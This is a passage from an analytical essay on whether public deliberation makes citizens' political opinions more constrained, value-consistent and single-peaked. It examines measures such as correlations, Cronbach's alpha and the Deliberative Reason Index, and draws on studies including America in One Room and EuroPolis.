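To average the correlations between answers, researchers have to decide which answers belong together. They can use arithmetic to decide this for spending, taxes and borrowing, but not for prison sentences and immigration. If they score support for long sentences and support for low immigration in the same direction, they are using a pattern from party politics, and participants who abandon that pattern will look less constrained. Researchers can avoid the choice by ignoring whether correlations are positive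 or negative, but then any strong correlation counts as evidence that opinions fit together.

Another approach is to measure how consistently people answer the questions that make up a scale, usually with Cronbach's alpha. For *k* questions with an average correlation of *r*, and answers scored to have equal variance, alpha is *kr*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). Four questions about crime with an average correlation of 0.20 have an alpha of 0.50. If the average correlation rises to 0.30, alpha rises to 0.63. Survey researchers call this the scale's reliability, but it differs from test-retest reliability because people could give four consistent answers on Sunday and four different but equally consistent answers a month later.

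In factor models, answers depend partly on a few underlying dimensions, such as left–right ideology. Each question has a loading, which in the simplest case is its correlation with the dimension. If one dimension explains all the correlations between questions, the correlation between any two is the product of their loadings, so loadings of 0.6 and 0.5 imply a correlation of 0.30. Researchers can also use these models to detect one dimension splitting into two. Participants might start by judging every crime policy as tough or soft, and finish by thinking about punishment and prevention separately. Alpha for the whole set of questions would probably fall, even though participants had learned to draw a useful distinction.

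All these measures also depend on how much people disagree. If opinions on police and taxes correlate at 0.50, and discussion halves the variance of opinions on police without otherwise changing the relationship between the two, the correlation drops to about 0.38. *Deliberative Distortions?*, an analysis of 21 Deliberative Polls, found only a slight tendency for members of a discussion group to converge, so this effect is probably small at most events.

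### What forums and polls have examined

Sturgis, Roberts and Allum (2005), in *A different take on the deliberative poll*, looked beyond the totals for each question to constraint, which they define as consistency that comes from a mixture of logical, social and psychological sources. They compared the statistical associations among attitude questions in the first and later surveys of five polls, held in Britain in the 1990s on a broad range of issues. An association between two questions doesn't show which of these sources produced it. Blumenau cites their work among studies that demonstrate effects of deliberation on attitudes, which is a weaker claim than that deliberation makes opinions fit together.

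Gastil and Dillard (1999), in *Increasing Political Sophistication Through Public Deliberation*, studied the National Issues Forums, which are face-to-face discussions of public issues. They set out to measure the coherence, integration, differentiation and detail of participants' political beliefs. They gave participants questionnaires before and after the forums, ran separate studies on seven issues, and combined the results in a meta-analysis. They report that participants' beliefs became more integrated and more differentiated, and that participants became less uncertain of their attitudes. Their summary does not list gains in coherence or detail.

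Psychologists who study schemas, the organised knowledge people use to think about a subject, usually define differentiation as distinguishing more aspects of the subject, and integration as connecting those aspects. Ruth's view of burglary becomes more differentiated if she starts to distinguish teenagers on a first offence from professionals. It becomes more integrated if she connects her view of each group to her beliefs about what prison does to people. She could become surer that burglars belong in prison without either change.

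More differentiation can weaken constraint. If Ruth comes to want prison for professionals and community service for teenagers, her answer to one sentencing question predicts her answer to another less well. Less uncertainty doesn't guarantee that her opinions fit together better either, since she can become more certain of two that conflict. Some of the gains might come from answering the questions twice, as with McGuire's students.

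### Why a correlation might rise

Suppose that support for higher unemployment benefits and support for a higher top rate of tax become more strongly correlated after a weekend of deliberation. The participants may simply be answering with less random error. Or they may have noticed a reason that applies to both policies. In Blumenau's example, someone who defends higher taxes on the rich because the poor don't have enough to get by sees that the same reason supports higher unemployment benefits. Or they may have learned that left-wing parties tend to favour both policies, and changed whichever of their opinions didn't fit this pattern.

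Researchers can partly tell these apart by looking inside each party. In a sample with equal numbers of supporters of two parties, the covariance between two opinions, which is the correlation before dividing by the spread of each, splits exactly into two terms:

covariance = average covariance within the parties + (party gap on issue A × party gap on issue B)/4

The party gap on an issue is the difference between the two parties' average answers. When people learn their party's line, the gaps widen and the last term grows, but opinions among supporters of the same party need not become more closely linked. A reason that connects two issues should also link opinions on them among people who vote the same way. It should have little effect on the links between issues it doesn't bear on, whereas less noise in people's answers should strengthen the links between all related issues.

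Party politics can connect people's opinions on issues that are not logically related. Americans' opinions on abortion were essentially unrelated to their opinions on government health insurance in 1972, but by 2004 the two were positively correlated. Over the same years, opinions on abortion also became linked to party. It is hard to think of a new argument from that period that would connect the two issues.

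### When partisans leave the party line

If moving towards their party's positions can make people more constrained, moving away from them can have the opposite effect. This probably happened at America in One Room, which Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021) describe in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* In September 2019, 526 registered voters gathered in Dallas for a long weekend to discuss immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. They rated 47 proposals from 0 (strong opposition) to 10 (strong support). A control group of 844 answered essentially the same questions without deliberating.

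Fishkin and colleagues classed 26 of the proposals as extremely polarised. On each, at least 15 percent of Democrats started at one end of the scale and at least 15 percent of Republicans at the other, and most of each party's supporters who took a side leaned towards their party's end. After the weekend, the party averages were closer together on 22 of the 26.

| Proposal | Democrats, before and after | Republicans, before and after | Party gap, before and after |
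|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | 3.30, 2.39 | 7.05, 4.72 | 3.75, 2.33 |
| Repeal the Affordable Care Act | 1.87, 1.84 | 7.52, 5.72 | 5.65, 3.88 |
| Raise the federal minimum wage to $15 | 8.31, 6.34 | 3.26, 2.57 | 5.05, 3.77 |
| Give every newborn a government-funded bond | 6.82, 3.51 | 2.68, 1.35 | 4.14, 2.16 |
| Adopt a Green New Deal | 8.10, 7.94 | 3.50, 2.96 | 4.59, 4.98 |

Compared with the control group, the parties moved significantly closer, or ended on the same side, on 20 of the 26 more polarised proposals. The Green New Deal was one of the exceptions, because Republican support fell further than Democratic support. Random errors in individual answers largely cancel out in a party's average, so steadier answering can't explain why the parties moved closer. On the 21 less polarised proposals, they moved significantly closer only five times, so party differences shrank mostly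 on the issues where they had been largest.

Fishkin and colleagues report party averages in their main results, not correlations between proposals, so it is an inference that correlations along left–right lines fell. For refugees and the Affordable Care Act, the party term in the formula above, which is the part of the covariance that comes from party differences, fell by more than half, from (3.75 × 5.65)/4, or 5.3, before deliberation to (2.33 × 3.88)/4, or 2.3, afterwards. If the standard deviation within each party was 3 points both times, and opinions on the two proposals were unrelated within parties, the correlation would drop from 0.36 to 0.20.

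However, people may have begun to connect the two proposals for reasons unrelated to party. On the same assumptions, a new correlation of about 0.21 within each party would fully offset the fall. The data are public, so a researcher could check whether this happened.

Some of the reasons participants gave would make their opinions match their party's positions less closely without making their thinking worse. Democrats worried about what some of the economic proposals would cost, given the national debt, and about imposing one minimum wage on places with very different conditions. If a Democrat still wants protection for people brought to the country illegally as children, but now thinks $15 an hour is too much for a poor rural county, her opinions have become harder to predict from her party. They are still consistent with each other, because her reason for changing her mind about wages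 has no bearing on immigration.

Fishkin and colleagues think partisans moved because they had formed their views without seriously considering the other side's arguments. This is plausible, and participants did gain knowledge over the weekend, but party averages can't show that the people who moved had reasoned better. On immigration, most of the movement was by Republicans towards Democratic positions, and some of these Republicans may have gone along with their discussion group, even though the final questionnaires were confidential.

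### Opinions that correlate and opinions that move together

Correlations measure only static constraint. Coppock and Green tested for dynamic constraint, where a change in one opinion leads to changes in others, by assigning people to read one of four newspaper opinion pieces or none. They recruited two samples of ordinary Americans online and a third sample of 2,181 congressional staff, journalists, and people working in politics and finance. Each piece took a libertarian position on a different subject: transport infrastructure, a flat tax, veterans' health care or the financial industry. All four criticised government waste or interference in markets, so a reader who took that general lesson from one piece should have become more sceptical of government on the other subjects too.

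The professionals showed more static constraint, as Converse would have expected. Their answers on different subjects correlated at .22 on average, compared with .06 and .00 in the two public samples. The pieces persuaded people on the subjects they discussed, where 39 of 48 estimated effects were statistically significant. Only 9 of 144 effects on other subjects were significant, and none remained so after correction for the number of tests. Across the three samples, opinions on other subjects moved 1.4 percent as much as opinions on the subject of the piece, with a 95 percent interval from −8 to 6 percent. The professionals' opinions showed no clear spillover either, although the estimate for them alone is imprecise.

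This is not necessarily illogical, since someone can decide that the government runs veterans' hospitals badly and still think it should regulate banks. The result of a second experiment by Coppock and Green is harder to explain this way. They asked people whether employers should have the right to refuse to hire gay men and lesbians, and for a random half they specified employers with deeply held religious convictions. This wording raised agreement by 0.44 points on a seven-point scale, but that half was no more willing to excuse local officials with religious objections from issuing marriage licences to same-sex couples. Answers to such questions were fairly strongly correlated across people, but changing one answer barely changed the others.

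One objection is that the people easiest to persuade may be those whose opinions are least connected, while people with tightly connected beliefs resist the first change. Coppock and Green accept that their experiments don't rule this out. Their partial answer is a study in which a graph made the rise in income inequality look steeper. The graph added roughly 25 percentage points to the share of people who believed that inequality had risen, but had little effect on how fair people thought the economic system was.

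Studies of deliberation measure static constraint, which is how well people's opinions on different issues predict each other at one point in time. Participants in Dallas discussed all five subjects, so if someone changed her mind about both immigration and health care, researchers can't tell from her answers whether one change led to the other. A poll could test this by randomly assigning some groups to discuss immigration and others health care, then asking everyone about both.

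One kind of constraint can rise without the other. Suppose discussion makes everyone a point more favourable to admitting refugees, and this in turn makes everyone a point more favourable to work visas. The opinions are dynamically constrained, but the correlation between them does not change. In Dallas, both parties moved in a pro-immigration direction on four of the five polarised immigration proposals. A single change in attitude to immigration may have shifted opinions on several policies, or separate arguments about each policy may have happened to favour the same side.

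Deliberation can also lower static constraint by changing many people's opinions on individual issues. In *Beyond Polarization*, Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026) examined two large online Deliberative Polls, one on the metaverse and one on generative AI, both with randomly assigned control groups. They ranked people by their answers to each question and measured how much the ranking changed between the first survey and the last. It changed more among people who deliberated than among controls on 97 percent of questions in one poll and 93 percent in the other. Goyal and colleagues suggest that this happened because people reconsidered their views, and not just because everyone drifted in the same direction.

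Their measure follows one question at a time, so it doesn't show whether the links between questions changed. But reshuffling on this scale could weaken them. Suppose that two opinions correlate at 0.40, and deliberation replaces a fifth of the variance in each with something unrelated to what people thought before. The new correlation is 0.8 × 0.40 + 0.2 × *c*, where *c* is the correlation between the two new parts. If people change their minds about each issue separately, as Coppock and Green's readers did, *c* is zero and the correlation falls to 0.32. It rises only if *c* is greater than 0.40, the correlation between the old opinions.

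Discussion may connect people's opinions on different issues better than reading does. Coppock and Green cite an experiment by Broockman and Kalla in which doorstep conversations about transgender rights also changed people's opinions on gay rights. In one of their own experiments, Coppock and Green found that between 24 and 30 percent of respondents contradicted themselves about public spending, for example by wanting smaller government but more money for education. The researchers pointed out the contradiction to a random half of these people and asked them about education again, then asked everyone about five other areas of spending. Among those who preferred smaller government, people who had been told of their contradiction favoured less spending in these areas than people who had not, by 0.15 to 0.17 on a scale from −1 to 1.

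Someone in a discussion group could easily point out Ruth's contradictions in the same way. She might then think harder about what she wants, or she might just avoid being caught again. Coppock and Green suspect that politicians and activists develop consistent opinions partly to avoid criticism from party leaders, interest groups and commentators, who object whenever they depart from the positions expected of them.

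### Constraint without good reasons

Some political scientists regard constraint as a good in itself. Popa (2012), in *What helps citizens to have consistent attitudes?*, calls it important for the quality of electoral decisions, and ultimately of democracy. This view has some merit because voters have to choose among a few parties, each offering a package of policies. Someone whose opinions match one of the packages can easily tell which party to support. If most voters are like that, a winning party has a better claim to a mandate for its whole programme.

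But an opinion that helps someone choose a party may still have no good reason behind it. If one person copies ten opinions from a party and another reaches the same ten by working through each issue, they contribute equally to every correlation. Someone who follows the evidence on each issue will often look unconstrained. Whether prison makes people more likely to reoffend has nothing to do with whether a higher minimum wage reduces employment, so that person may well agree with the left on one and the right on the other.

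Ruth's budget is different because the money for more police has to come from taxes, borrowing or cuts elsewhere. If she still wants more police, lower taxes and less borrowing after the discussion, but would cut nothing, then the discussion has not made her views fit together. Most pairs of issues are not linked by arithmetic in this way. To judge whether Ruth's opinions on prison and immigration fit together, a researcher would first have to find out what she values and what she believes each policy would do.

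## Whether policy choices come to follow from people's own values and reasons

Ruth's choice of longer sentences conflicts with her aim of preventing reoffending, because she believes that prison hardens people. Discussion might lead her to change the choice or to recognise another aim that supports it, and either would make her choice follow better from her own values and beliefs. Few studies have tested for this improvement in individual people, and those that did found little sign that discussion or argument produces it. More encouragingly, the Deliberative Reason Index, which compares participants' reasons and policy rankings, rose in most of the forums where researchers calculated it. But a group could get a perfect score even if every member chose the policy that their own reasons count against.

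### Predicting a choice from a person's values

To test value-policy consistency, a researcher can ask Ruth what she cares about and what she thinks each policy would do, work out which policy should suit her best, and see whether she chooses it. Suppose she rates the importance of preventing reoffending at 9 out of 10 and of punishing offenders at 4. She then scores each policy's effect on each aim from −2 to +2. She gives longer sentences −1 for preventing reoffending and +2 for punishment, and gives rehabilitation +1 and 0. Multiplying each effect by the aim's importance and adding the results gives (9 × −1) + (4 × 2) = −1 for longer sentences and (9 × 1) + (4 × 0) = 9 for rehabilitation, so she should choose rehabilitation.

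If she had given punishment 10 instead of 4, longer sentences would have scored higher, 11 to 9, so the test depends on accurately measuring how important each aim is to her. People also may not add up their reasons like this. Someone who thinks a policy violates a basic right may reject it however good its other effects are.

If deliberation helps, the share of participants who choose the option their values predict should rise after the event, and it should rise less in a control group. The values should come from the survey taken before the event. Otherwise, the share could rise because people kept their choices and adjusted their values to fit them.

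Most surveys don't contain enough detail to show whether each person's policy choices follow from their own values and reasons, so researchers estimate how strongly a general value or feeling predicts policy attitudes across people, and check whether the link gets stronger after deliberation. Smets and Isernia did this in *The Role of Deliberation in Attitude Change*, using data from EuroPolis, a three-day Deliberative Poll held around the June 2009 European Parliament elections. About 330 participants answered questions before the event, on arrival, at the end, and in the weeks after the election. About 730 people whom the organisers had not invited answered only the first and last questionnaires.

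One index measured general hostility to immigrants from 1 to 5, and two others measured how far people saw immigration as a cultural or an economic threat, from 0 to 10. If deliberation helps people connect their general outlook to specific issues, each extra point of hostility should go with more additional perceived threat after the event than before it. Smets and Isernia ran similar tests on the European Union and climate change. The table gives the strength of each link, calculated from their simpler models. The last column shows how much more the link grew among participants than among controls.

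| Attitude, and what predicts it | Controls, first and last survey | Participants, first and last survey | Extra growth among participants (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration as a cultural threat, from hostility to immigrants | 0.77, 1.09 | 1.25, 1.39 | −0.19 (0.20) |
| Immigration as an economic threat, from hostility to immigrants | 0.59, 0.65 | 1.07, 1.20 | 0.07 (0.20) |
| EU membership as a benefit, from feeling European | 0.17, 0.17 | 0.18, 0.13 | −0.05 (0.03) |
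| Putting growth before the climate, from left–right position | 0.14, 0.04 | 0.29, 0.29 | 0.10 (0.10) |

Smets and Isernia's figures don't support their conclusion that deliberation strengthened the link between people's predispositions and their attitudes to immigration. The link was already much stronger among participants than among controls in the first survey, before the organisers had invited anyone. For cultural threat, it then grew less among participants than among controls, and for economic threat it grew only slightly more. None of the four differences in growth is statistically significant. The gap in the first survey remained after Smets and Isernia reweighted the two groups to match on age, gender and education. The most likely explanation is that people whose views on immigration already followed their predispositions were more willing to take part.

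The study can't rule out a sizable effect. For economic threat, the 95 percent interval runs from about −0.3 to 0.5, and an increase of 0.5 would be nearly half the participants' starting figure. The measure is also doubtful, because the hostility index includes policy opinions, such as whether illegal immigrants should have access to national health care, and so partly measures constraint between such opinions. Like constraint, the link could weaken because people were reasoning better.

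Citizens' assemblies on electoral reform gave people much longer to think. *When Citizens Decide* (Fournier, van der Kolk and colleagues, 2011) examines three of them, in British Columbia, the Netherlands and Ontario, where governments asked randomly selected citizens to design an electoral system. The British Columbia assembly's 160 members spent about a year studying electoral systems and deciding whether the province needed a new one (Lang, 2007).

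Electoral reform is a good subject for testing whether people's policy choices match their values because the effects of electoral systems are fairly well understood. Someone who wants each party's share of seats to match its share of votes has a reason to prefer proportional representation, while someone who wants a single representative for each small district has a reason to keep the old system. *Do citizens' assemblies make reasoned choices?* (Blais, Carty and Fournier, 2009) treats the British Columbia assembly as a test of whether ordinary citizens can make reasoned decisions on a complex subject. The assembly's members said they wanted proportional results, more choice for voters and effective local representation. They then voted by 146 to 7 for the single transferable vote, in which people rank candidates in districts that elect several members. This system serves the first two aims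 well and the third reasonably well.

The assembly's decision fits its values, but that is weak evidence about individuals. When 95 percent of members vote the same way, differences in their values can explain very little of how they voted, and some may have followed the rest. Members' ratings of each system would be more useful. Someone who cares unusually strongly about having one local representative should rate the single transferable vote lower than other members do, even if she votes for it. If deliberation works, ratings should follow members' own priorities more closely at the end of the year than at the start.

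### What counter-arguments do

A year-long assembly changes too many things at once to isolate the effect of argument. In *The Limits of Deliberative Discussion*, Jackman and Sniderman (2006) reduced political discussion to a single exchange, using an experiment within a large opinion survey in France. They tested whether argument brings people closer to policies that fit their general ideological outlook. The share of people who took the side that fitted their outlook did not rise, and argument led at least as many people to ideologically inconsistent positions as to consistent ones.

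Jackman and Sniderman explain this by assuming that people can only support or oppose a policy, that the arguments on both sides are equally good, and that politically sophisticated people are more likely to choose the side that fits their most carefully considered view. A counter-argument therefore challenges people whether or not their position already fits their considered view.

The arithmetic is unfavourable if most people start on the right side. Let *p* be the share who do. If counter-arguments move a share *a* of them away, and a share *b* of everyone else across, the share on the right side changes by

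(1 − *p*)*b* − *pa*

Suppose 60 percent of people start on the side that fits their outlook. If counter-arguments persuade 20 percent of them and 30 percent of the others to switch, 12 percent of the sample moves each way and the share on the fitting side stays at 60 percent. People who start on the wrong side therefore have to be one and a half times as easy to persuade just to keep that share from falling. If 80 percent start on the right side, the others have to be four times as easy. By the same reasoning, argument should help more on unfamiliar issues, where fewer people have found the side that suits them.

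This result casts doubt on the idea that mere exposure to opposing views makes people more consistent. It applies less to long discussions, in which people can ask questions, reply, and find out that an argument rests on a mistake. It is reasonable for a survey experiment to assume that both sides' arguments are equally good, but in a real discussion one side may have better arguments. General ideology is also a crude standard, because people can depart from it for reasons that follow from their own values.

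### Working through the consequences alone

In the Choice Questionnaire, people read about policy options and their likely consequences, judge how good or bad each consequence would be, and then choose. The Dutch researchers Willem Saris, Peter Neijens and Jan de Ridder developed it in the 1980s to find out how people wanted the Netherlands to generate electricity, and evaluated it on the country's choice about nuclear power. Van Knippenberg and Daamen (1996), in *Providing Information in Public Opinion Surveys*, stress that it is meant to help people use information as well as receive it.

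This lets researchers compare each person's choice with that person's own ratings, which the EuroPolis data weren't detailed enough to allow. If someone rates the consequences of gas more favourably overall than those of nuclear power but still chooses nuclear power, the choice doesn't follow from the ratings.

*Informed and uninformed public opinions*, a Dutch study, applied the method to carbon capture, the trapping of carbon dioxide from sources such as power stations to store it underground. In the study, 995 people received information that experts considered necessary for judging six options, and another 327 answered a traditional questionnaire. Most people knew little about the subject, but those who received no information were still inclined to give opinions, and these opinions had little predictive value. This supports Converse's suspicion that many survey answers don't express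 a real preference.

Other researchers have compared the questionnaire with group discussion. They gave everyone the same facts about two carbon-capture options, then had some people complete the questionnaire and others join a focus group. People who completed the questionnaire gave more consistent, stable and confident opinions. This is some evidence against the idea that people reason better together, though a focus group is much shorter and less organised than a Deliberative Poll. The questionnaire also favours consistency, because people rate every consequence just before they choose. Some may pick the option whose consequences they rated best just to avoid contradicting themselves.

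Ordinary surveys may have a weaker version of this effect. *Deliberation from within* (Fournier, Turgeon and colleagues) tests whether answering a long, balanced set of questions about an election helps people work out how they want to vote. It uses the 2006 Canadian Election Study, which asked everyone their voting intention near the start of an interview and again at the end, after about 25 minutes of questions. About 11 percent changed their answer, half of them from undecided to a party.

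After the election, interviewers asked people how they had voted. Among those who had changed their answer during the pre-election interview, the later answer matched the reported vote 50.1 percent of the time and the earlier one 35.9 percent. If these changes had been random, the two answers should have predicted the vote about equally well. Across the whole sample, however, the later answer's advantage was tiny and not statistically significant, since most people had given the same answer twice. An earlier experiment, in the 1988 election study, asked a random half of respondents the question early in the interview and the rest late. It also found no significant gain in accuracy from asking late, although slightly fewer people said they were undecided when asked late.

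Writing down reasons did not make Blumenau's respondents more consistent, but answering other people's questions may have helped a few Canadians. A questionnaire covers leaders, parties and issues that a person might not think of alone. Still, a vote that matches an earlier intention need not follow from the voter's values. Some people who first said they were undecided may also only have been reluctant to name a party to a stranger.

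### How the Deliberative Reason Index works

In *How Deliberation Happens*, Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues (2023) draw on the theory that people reason badly alone but well in groups, where they have to convince others and answer their objections. Their Deliberative Reason Index therefore measures consistency between people. If a group shares an understanding of how considerations bear on the decision, members who see the issue similarly should want similar policies, and disagreements about policy should be in proportion to disagreements about the considerations.

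Participants begin by placing 20 to 40 statements on a scale from "most agree" to "most disagree". The statements come from public debate and cover facts, values and personal attitudes. A citizens' jury in Far North Queensland considered the Bloomfield Track, a road through the Daintree rainforest. Its statements included claims that erosion from the track was permanently damaging the coral reefs below it, and that everyone in Queensland was better off for having such a road.

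Participants then rank a short list of policies, usually fewer than ten. The Queensland jurors had five, ranging from sealing the track with bitumen to closing it and restoring the land.

Next, the researchers take every possible pair of participants and calculate two correlations. One shows how similarly the two people judged the statements, and the other shows how similarly they ranked the policies. The Queensland analysis covered 12 jurors, which makes 12 × 11/2, or 66 pairs. Each pair becomes a point on a graph, with agreement on considerations along the horizontal axis and agreement on policies up the vertical one. Pairs whose two correlations are equal lie on a diagonal line. For a pair with correlations *c* and *p*, the shortest distance to that line is

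distance = |*c* − *p*|/√2

Suppose Ruth and her neighbour agree closely on considerations about crime, with a correlation of 0.8, but their policy rankings correlate at only 0.2. Their distance is 0.6/1.41, or 0.42. Ruth and her brother-in-law disagree about most things, with correlations of −0.3 on considerations and −0.4 on policy rankings, so their distance is 0.1/1.41, or 0.07. Ruth is much more consistent with her brother-in-law than with her neighbour, because she and he disagree about policy roughly as much as they disagree about considerations.

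Finally, the researchers combine the distances of all the pairs that include a person into a score for that person, and average these scores for the group. They rescale the results so that shorter distances give higher scores. Most groups score between 0 and 1, and answers with no pattern give a score near 0. Scores can be negative when people who agree on considerations disagree sharply on policy.

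Whether a score is good depends on the survey. When two people order *n* items at random, the correlation between their orderings averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√(*n* − 1). That is about 0.19 for 30 statements and 0.50 for five policies, so two people answering at random will be about 0.30 from the line on average. With nine policies, the standard deviation for policies drops to 0.35 and the average distance to about 0.23. Random answers therefore look more consistent when the list of policies is longer. Niemeyer and colleagues caution that scores are strictly comparable only between groups that answered the same survey, and their main evidence is the change within each forum.

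### What happened in the forums

Niemeyer and colleagues calculated the index before and after 19 forums, all in Western countries. Seventeen involved ordinary citizens and two involved stakeholders, people with a particular interest in the issue. The index rose in 16 of the 19. In a statistical model that allowed for differences between forums, taking part raised the index by 0.113, a useful gain on a scale that mostly runs from 0 to 1. The analysis covers only 387 of the 722 people who deliberated, so it could overstate the effect if those who answered the surveys were more engaged than the rest.

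The Queensland jury's score improved from −0.07 to 0.49. Before they met, the jurors already agreed on many considerations but not on what to do about the road. Niemeyer and colleagues attribute this mismatch to misleading claims made in the public debate by campaigners for both development and conservation. After deliberating, the jurors ranked the policies much more alike, in line with their agreement on considerations.

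A study in Uppsala, Sweden, provides better evidence that deliberation caused the gains, because it included a control group that answered the same surveys at the same times without deliberating. All three groups started with fairly high scores. The two groups that deliberated improved substantially and the control group did not, so answering the survey twice is not enough to explain the rise. But Niemeyer and colleagues had only 39 people in control groups, and most of the other forums had no control group.

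The Uppsala groups also prepared differently. One was briefed on how to deliberate, while the other did more to build trust and shared habits of discussion, and practised mindfulness techniques meant to make people more aware of their own reasoning. The second group's score rose more. Across all the forums, Niemeyer and colleagues rated this kind of group building on five levels. At level four, participants write their own principles for the discussion instead of being given them by the organisers. Each extra level was associated with a score 0.076 higher, a stronger association than for any other feature of the forums. Group building seemed to matter most on complex issues, where forums with little of it gained less. Longer forums did not do better overall.

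Only the Uppsala group reached level five, and forums with more group building differed from the rest in other ways too. A 2025 analysis added three Swiss forums, for a total of 22 forums and 427 people. None of the 22 combined group building with a final vote, so participants who built a group may have done better partly because they weren't preparing to vote. One Italian forum, in Valsamoggia, held an improvised vote after a short discussion, which the researchers think pushed people into fixed positions.

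In the larger analysis, the index rose in 19 of the 22 forums, significantly in 14, and fell significantly in one. The average gain was large, at 0.89 standard deviations, but gains varied greatly between forums. They were small or absent when stakeholders deliberated on a decision they could strongly influence, perhaps because they had more reason to bargain than to reconsider. Ordinary citizens did well in long forums with strong group building, no vote and little direct influence on policy. They also did well when they had a lot of influence over a fairly simple decision, such as plans for a bridge.

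The significance tests for single forums probably overstate the evidence. Niemeyer and colleagues tested whether participants' individual scores had risen, but these scores are not independent, because the distance between any two people counts towards both of their scores. If one of twelve jurors changes her ranking, the other eleven jurors' scores change too, even if their answers don't. The consistency of the results across forums is more convincing than any one of these tests.

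Dropouts can also change the result. At one forum on climate change, the most committed sceptics left when they realised their view would not prevail. Niemeyer and colleagues report that the remaining group reasoned better afterwards. They may be right, but a group's score can also rise without anyone improving if the members who fit the group least drop out.

### Agreement, conformity and borrowed frameworks

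The main objection to the index is that it could rise without anyone thinking harder. If a group comes to agree on every consideration and every policy, every pair of members ends up at the top right of the graph, close to the diagonal. This happens whether good arguments persuaded them or they gave in to the loudest person in the room. People could also become consistent with one another by adopting the same expert's account of which considerations matter and what follows from them.

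Niemeyer and colleagues reply that conformity should usually lower the index, because people would move closer on policy without moving closer on considerations. This is true only if their agreement on policy is already as strong as their agreement on considerations. Ruth and her neighbour correlate at 0.8 on considerations but only 0.2 on policy, so conformity would raise their index. If Ruth copies enough of her neighbour's policy ranking to bring that correlation up to 0.8, their distance falls from 0.42 to zero, even though she hasn't reconsidered any of her reasons. The Queensland jurors also started out agreeing more on considerations than on policy, a pattern Niemeyer and colleagues call typical of many of their forums. Conformity on policy alone could therefore have produced some of the gains.

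Their other replies are stronger. Participants answered the surveys in private, so they gained nothing socially by pretending to agree. More importantly, pairs who still disagreed about both considerations and policies also moved closer to the diagonal. Pressure to agree can't easily explain why their levels of disagreement on the two became more similar.

Niemeyer and colleagues argue that a whole group would be unlikely to borrow an expert's framework unless the expert's account were unusually comprehensive and persuasive, especially when advocates from different sides were speaking. Their checks found no sign that experts' framing drove the gains. They add that there is nothing wrong with adopting an expert's framework after reflection, which is fair, but the index doesn't show whether anyone reflected. They also accept that information alone can raise the index somewhat, and that its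 effect is hard to separate from that of discussion. Experiments that vary the framing would test its influence better than any score from a single forum.

A permutation test can help with the problem of agreement. *deliberr* (Umbelino and Veri, 2026) provides free software that calculates the index and tests whether the links between considerations and policies could be due to chance. The program shuffles the data, 10,000 times by default, and reports how often the shuffled answers score at least as high as the real ones.

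Suppose the test gives each participant someone else's policy ranking. In a group that agrees on everything, the rankings are all alike, so the shuffled scores are about as high as the real one. The test then finds no evidence of a link, even if the index is high. Now suppose the group is split over drug addiction. One camp sees addiction as an illness and wants treatment, while the other blames dealers' profits and wants tougher penalties for dealers. After shuffling, many people who see addiction as an illness have a ranking that puts penalties first. This moves their rankings further from those of others in their camp, and the index falls well below its real value.

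Such a test would usefully supplement the before-and-after results. If a forum's index rises but the real answers no longer score higher than the shuffled ones, the rise may reflect agreement alone. That wouldn't prove the participants reasoned badly, since people can agree for good reasons. The software includes answers from 24 forums, so researchers can check how many of the gains exceed what agreement alone would produce. It also offers an original and an adjusted formula for the index and uses the adjusted one by default, so researchers should check that any gain appears under both.

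### Scoring a person against the group

Niemeyer and Veri (2022) describe the deliberative reason index as a property of the group. Each participant has an individual score, but it depends on who else is in the group, so the same person giving the same answers could score high in one group and low in another.

A low score doesn't necessarily mean that a juror's choice conflicts with her reasons. Suppose two Queensland jurors rate nearly all the statements alike but disagree completely on whether any development is acceptable in a World Heritage area. Their ratings might still correlate at 0.8. If the juror who rejects all development wants the road closed and the other wants it sealed, their policy rankings might correlate at −0.6. Both are following their own reasons, but the pair falls 0.99 from the line, a very poor result, because the index gives the one decisive statement no more weight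 than the others.

A group can also get a high score when its members' policy choices contradict their own values and beliefs. If everyone in Ruth's discussion group wanted above all to prevent reoffending, believed that prison makes it worse, and still ranked longer sentences first, every pair would agree perfectly on both considerations and policies. Every distance would be zero, and the group would get the best possible score even though each member had the same contradiction that Ruth started with.

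The same weakness affects groups that disagree. The correlation between two people's rankings stays the same if both reverse them. If everyone in the group divided over drug addiction reversed their policy ranking, those who see addiction as an illness would put treatment last and those who blame dealers' profits would put penalties last, but the correlations and the index wouldn't change. The permutation test would also give the same result, because the reversal leaves the shuffled scores unchanged. The index can show that considerations and policies are linked in the same way across a group, but not that the considerations support the policies.

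Real groups are unlikely to reverse their conclusions so neatly, and Niemeyer and colleagues deliberately avoid judging the content of what people decide. Their forums still provide good evidence that deliberation often helps people organise a disagreement. To find out whether Ruth's choice follows from her own values, a researcher also needs to know how far she thinks each consideration counts for or against each policy. Researchers could ask participants this alongside the usual statements and rankings, before and after the discussion, and then score each participant against their own reasons as well as against the group.

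## Whether rankings come to share a single dimension

Ruth's choices about her town's safety budget went in a circle, from police patrols to street lighting to a youth club and back to patrols. Majority votes in a town can also go in a circle, even if every resident ranks the options consistently. Some political theorists hope that deliberation prevents this by leading people to see the options as points on a single line. In nine Deliberative Polls, participants' rankings moved closer to a common line on most issues, and a randomised experiment links the largest gain to discussion of the issue itself. But part of the average gain may come from more people having a ranking at all, and a common line across a group is not evidence that any individual became more coherent.

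### Consistent people, inconsistent majorities

Suppose nine residents rank the three options like this:

| Residents | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Patrols | Lighting | Youth club |
| 3 | Lighting | Youth club | Patrols |
| 3 | Youth club | Patrols | Lighting |

Six of the nine residents prefer patrols to lighting, six prefer lighting to the youth club, and six prefer the youth club to patrols. Whichever option the town chooses, two thirds of its residents would prefer the same alternative. The Marquis de Condorcet described this pattern, called a majority cycle, in 1785.

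The order of the votes then decides the outcome. If the council first puts patrols against lighting, patrols win but then lose to the youth club. If it starts with lighting against the youth club, lighting wins but then loses to patrols. A chair who knows the rankings can get any result by choosing which pair comes first. The political scientist William Riker argued in 1982 that problems like this undermine the meaning of democratic decisions. Several researchers have since argued that cycles are rare in practice, though not everyone accepts this.

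Cycles cannot occur if the group's rankings are single-peaked, meaning that the options can be placed on one line so that everyone likes options less the further they lie, in either direction, from that person's favourite. The town might order its options from policing to prevention, with patrols at one end, lighting in the middle and the youth club at the other end. Someone whose favourite is patrols must then rank lighting second and the youth club last. Someone whose favourite is lighting can rank either of the others second, because the line shows only the order of the options, not the distances between them. The three residents who rank the youth club first and lighting last do not fit this order.

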